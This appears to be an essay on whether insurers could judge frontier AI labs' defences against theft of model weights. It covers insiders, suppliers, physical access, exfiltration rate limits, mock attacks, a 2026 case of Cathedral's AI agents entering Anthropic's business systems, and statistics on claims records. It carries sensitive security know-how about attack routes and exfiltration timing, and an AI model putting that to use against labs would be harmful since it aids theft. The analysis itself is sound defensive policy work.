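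A state may not need a model's weights if it can steal the lab's research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a spy could take these ideas, which staff carry in their heads and discuss in meetings. The people consulted for the paper rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every tier. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, and the FBI is exploring whether the engineer meant to offer information to the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Such a device could pick up a research idea, but not a model's weights, which run to terabytes.

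### What each kind of evidence could show

| Route | Questionnaire | External scan | Claims record | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | How many people can reach the weights | Nothing | Only insiders whom someone caught | Access lists and logs, but not loyalties |
| Suppliers | Which suppliers the lab knows it has | Some suppliers' exposed systems | Attacks that someone traced to a supplier | How far an attacker could get through a supplier |
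| Physical access | Whether the lab has guards and locks | Nothing | Break-ins that someone noticed | Whether a tester can get in or plant a device |
| Unknown software flaws | How many layers of defence the lab has | Which exposed software the lab runs | Flaws that came to light after an attack | Whether one flaw would be enough to reach the weights |

An insurer could write a much better questionnaire for a lab than the forms most companies fill in. It could base the questions on RAND's list of urgent measures, which frontier labs had not yet fully carried out in 2024. It could ask how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can reach them, and whether those people can copy the weights or only run the model through a restricted program. The answers would be specific enough for an inspector to check later. But a lab can answer honestly and still be wrong, because it may have unknowingly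 hired a spy and counted them among the people with legitimate access.

An external scan would add little. Scans mainly pick out the worst fifth of companies, and a lab with a large security team is unlikely to be among them.

An on-site inspection could reveal much more, especially about defences that work against many kinds of attack. RAND suggests one such defence, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. At a gigabit per second, an intruder could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. At ten megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, giving the lab much longer to notice. An inspector could test such a limit without knowing who might attack or how. The limit wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the inspector would also have to check the building's physical security.

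Layers of defence are harder to judge. Suppose a lab has four, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing against a determined attacker. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the attacker recruits an administrator who can switch off all four, the chance of a theft rises to about one in 100. An inspector could count the layers in an afternoon but would need far longer to find everyone who could disable all of them.

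The inspector would also have to visit sites other than the lab's headquarters. RAND lists five settings in which a lab may need to protect its weights, and one is the premises of another organisation that runs the model itself. A lab may also rent computers from a cloud company. In both cases, the inspector would need permission from companies that aren't the insurer's customers.

The most informative test would probably be a mock attack. RAND's requirements for SL3 already include an elite, well-funded outside team that can read the lab's designs and code and tests what an insider could do. An insurer could give such a team an ordinary employee's laptop and ask it to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. This would partly test several routes, because a bribed employee, a compromised supplier and an unknown software flaw can all give an attacker roughly an employee's access. If the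 team succeeded, the insurer would know that the lab had a serious problem, but if it gave up after six weeks, a state with several years and tools the team had never seen might still get through.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

The result of one outside test became public in October 2026, when Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited weaknesses in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for work such as sales and administration. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral said the agents reached information including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

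Anthropic, which had invited outside researchers to look for flaws, confirmed that Cathedral had got into a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. According to Yildirim, Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. A company representative told reporters that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day.

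The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral called it "a wake-up call for every company in America" in a draft report. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Each had something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in a falling-out between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic filed its investor prospectus on the day the story came out.

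凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, includes a more independent opinion. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though every company finds this hard.

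The test is good evidence that a route through suppliers led into Anthropic's business systems, but much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could reach the weights. The agents didn't reach them, but Cathedral says it was trying to touch as little data as possible, so nobody outside can tell how far the agents would have got if they had kept going, as an intelligence service would have. Salary records and internal messages could help such a service work out who has access to the weights and who might take a bribe, so breaking into personnel files could be the first step towards recruiting an insider.

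The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are mildly reassuring, since they suggest that the easier ways in were closed, at least to Cathedral's agents. The monitoring is harder to assess, because Anthropic said that it flagged "some" of the activity and an insurer would want to know how much it missed. An inspector with both companies' logs could settle much more than their statements do, by listing every system the agents reached and checking whether any account on those systems also gave access to the weights.

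### How much a clean record proves

The labs' claims records are private, but suppose that five labs have each gone three years without a claim for stolen weights, giving 15 lab-years without a known theft. If each lab had a chance *p* of a theft each year, and every theft was detected, the chance of seeing no thefts in that time would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 18 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the record is consistent with any yearly theft rate up to about 18 per cent. At that rate, there would be almost one theft a year, on average, among the five labs.

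Some thefts would never become known. If only 30 per cent of thefts did, and *p* is the yearly chance of a theft at one lab, the chance of a year with no known theft there would be 1 − 0.3*p*. The record would then be consistent with a theft rate of up to 60 per cent a year.

| Share of thefts that come to light | Highest yearly theft rate that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 50% | 36% |
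| 30% | 60% |
| 18% or less | 100% |

In the last row, the clean record is consistent with any rate of theft, even a theft at every lab every year. Nobody knows which row is right. The experts RAND spoke to said that the public never hears about most attacks by well-resourced states, but a lab could know about such an attack and tell only its insurer. Most intrusions by advanced attackers also last for years before anyone discovers them, so a clean record for 2026 may mean only that it is too early to know.

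Waiting for more data wouldn't help much. To show that the theft rate was below 1 per cent a year, the five labs would need about 60 years without a claim if every theft were detected, and about 200 years if 30 per cent were.

The record could even make the safer lab look worse. Suppose spies have a 5 per cent chance each year of robbing a lab that detects 80 per cent of thefts, and a 20 per cent chance of robbing a lab that detects 10 per cent. The careful lab would report a theft in 4 per cent of years and the careless one in 2 per cent. An insurer that raised premiums after a claim would usually penalise the lab with the better monitoring.

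In 2024, RAND counted one or perhaps two cases in which a leading model had leaked. People found out because copies appeared online, but a spy would have kept the copy private.

### What nuclear insurers check

Insurers have a better record with nuclear power, another industry with few sites and potentially enormous damage. American nuclear plants get some of their cover from American Nuclear Insurers, which pools risk among insurers, and some from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents, in addition to the government's own work.

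By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies a serious incident every four years and the government's figure one every 200 years, so it soon became clear that the insurers were closer. Their estimate was the right order of magnitude. Trout also gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents, although regulators and plant operators were working on the same problem.

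Insurers could make a good estimate for the whole industry without being able to tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. Agreement between their ratings and the regulator's would be better evidence that they can, because each inspects the plants for its own purposes. Frontier labs have no comparable US regulator whose findings an insurer could use to check its own.

The economics of nuclear inspection do carry over to frontier labs. Suppose a policy pays $2 billion for a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and regular inspections lead the lab to cut that chance by a quarter. The insurer saves an average of $5 million a year in claims. That is enough to keep several engineers at the lab full-time, which an insurer of haulage companies could not justify for one customer.

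Unlike corrosion in a nuclear plant's pipes, spies can change their methods when they learn what inspectors check. RAND gives many examples of states that used a new kind of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered it. Thefts are also much easier to hide than nuclear accidents. If spies stole from labs once every 400 lab-years, five labs would suffer one theft every 80 years on average, and their insurer might never hear about it.

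Trout accepts that intelligent adversaries made cyber risk hard for insurers to assess, and expects them to play a smaller part in AI risk. That seems right for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it doesn't apply to the theft of weights, where the risk comes entirely from an adversary.

Trout expects AI companies, like nuclear operators before them, to have some reason to want each other to be safe, because a disaster as visible as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt the whole industry. Secrecy would also weaken this motive in the case of theft, since a theft that nobody hears about wouldn't damage any company's reputation.

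### Compulsory cover and a mutual

Trout's article is a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance, with shallow questionnaires and premiums based mostly on revenue and sector. Few insurers employ people who could audit an AI system, and those that tried to do so might lose customers to less demanding rivals. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will often help AI companies limit their legal liability without making their systems much safer. They put more hope in laws such as California's S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.

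Trout supports such laws too, but argues that even crude prices do some good, because a premium based on size rises as a company does more of something risky and so discourages it from doing too much. This works for some risks. A lab that served twice as many customers would pay more, which makes sense if any of them might be harmed. But the premium wouldn't fall if the lab halved the number of staff who could copy the weights, even though changes like that make a spy's job harder. The price filings and claims studies mostly support Schwarcz and Wolff here, since size and industry often matter more than any answer about security.

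Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this by itself either. In the longer paper behind the article, Trout proposes a law that would require frontier labs to insure against catastrophes, but not against routine losses. The law would encourage them to form a mutual or another specialised insurer. It would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because a captive isn't independent enough to act as a check on its owner. Google and Microsoft already have captives. (Trout did the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, and without its money.)

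A mutual insurer owned by the labs would give them a reason to care about each other's security. With five equal members, a $2 billion loss would cost each of them $400 million, whichever lab caused it. The labs also employ many of the people best able to judge another lab's defences. But no lab would want a competitor to read a list of its weaknesses, so the mutual would need its own inspectors and a board that never saw their full reports. The mutual might also be lenient in ways that suited all its members. For example, if every lab thought isolating its research network would slow its work too much, the mutual might not require it.

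A more basic problem is that catastrophe cover, like a cyber policy, may pay nothing when a state secretly copies a model. The law could require the mutual to pay a fixed sum, say $500 million, into a public fund after each theft. The mutual would then have a good reason to prevent thefts, but also to avoid looking too hard for any that had already happened.

### Standards and verifiers

Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems directly and use the scores to set prices, because AI changes so quickly that past losses soon become a poor guide. They also recommend standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) and accredited auditors to check compliance. They compare this to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. AIUC has its own standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1.

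Such tests suit the risk a business takes in using an AI agent. An auditor can repeatedly try to trick the agent into revealing private data or paying the wrong person, and count how often it works. But the agent could pass every test while a spy copied the model behind it, because the tests cover the model's behaviour and not who can get hold of its weights. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest other arrangements, including a mutual for frontier developers and government support.

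A government could also license verifiers to inspect the labs' own security. It could require them to be competent and independent, and assign them to labs so that no lab could shop for a lenient one. It is less clear what the verifiers should test. RAND's lists of controls are the obvious place to start, but RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A verifier could confirm that a lab had every control on the list for SL4, but RAND's experts disagreed about whether those controls would stop an intelligence service.

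### Clearance and confidentiality

To test a lab's defences against real states, an inspector would need to know what those states are doing now, and governments classify much of that information. The insurer's staff would need security clearances, and an intelligence agency would have to be willing to brief them. The inspector might also have to rely on the government for some of the evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the highest levels of protection for research ideas could involve shielded rooms, limits on researchers' travel and government-standard vetting of staff. They think a lab might not manage some of these without government help. If the government did the vetting, an insurer that checked it would mostly be checking the government's work.

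Clearances would create other problems. Suppose an agency tells a cleared inspector that a foreign service has compromised a type of network equipment the lab uses. The inspector could tell the lab to replace the equipment, but perhaps not why. The insurer's pricing staff and reinsurers might not have clearances, so they would have to accept a higher price without knowing the reason. The agency could more easily warn the lab directly. The insurer would add only a higher premium if the lab ignored the warning, which could still be useful if the lab was reluctant to act.

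The inspectors would also become targets. RAND lists suppliers with access to a lab's information among the ways attackers could reach its weights, and a mutual insurer's detailed reports on five labs would show an attacker how to break into all of them. The insurer could reduce this risk by leaving each report at the lab and taking away only a rating.

The public would benefit from the rating only if the insurer could share it. A lab would have good reasons to object, since a list of its weaknesses would help attackers and might lead shareholders to sue. A single level on RAND's scale would reveal much less. If an insurer announced that a lab had reached SL3 but not SL4, foreign spies would learn only that an attack had a reasonable chance of succeeding, which they probably assume already.

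Without a published rating, outsiders could treat the insurance itself as a sign of good security if insurers turned away labs that failed an inspection. But Trout notes that a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude AI companies, and a compulsory scheme might have to cover every lab so that each could obey the law. Outsiders would then learn very little from the fact that a lab was insured. The useful information would be in the premium and the conditions, which insurers and their customers usually keep private.

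The law could instead require the insurer to report in confidence to a government body its rating and any serious weakness the lab had refused to fix. An insurer can charge more or threaten to cancel the policy over such a weakness, but a government could have the power to stop the lab from training a more capable model until it fixed the weakness. A lab that knew this might try to show its inspectors less, much as companies keep breach reports from their insurers. The inspectors would therefore need a legal right to read the logs, question staff and run mock attacks without warning.
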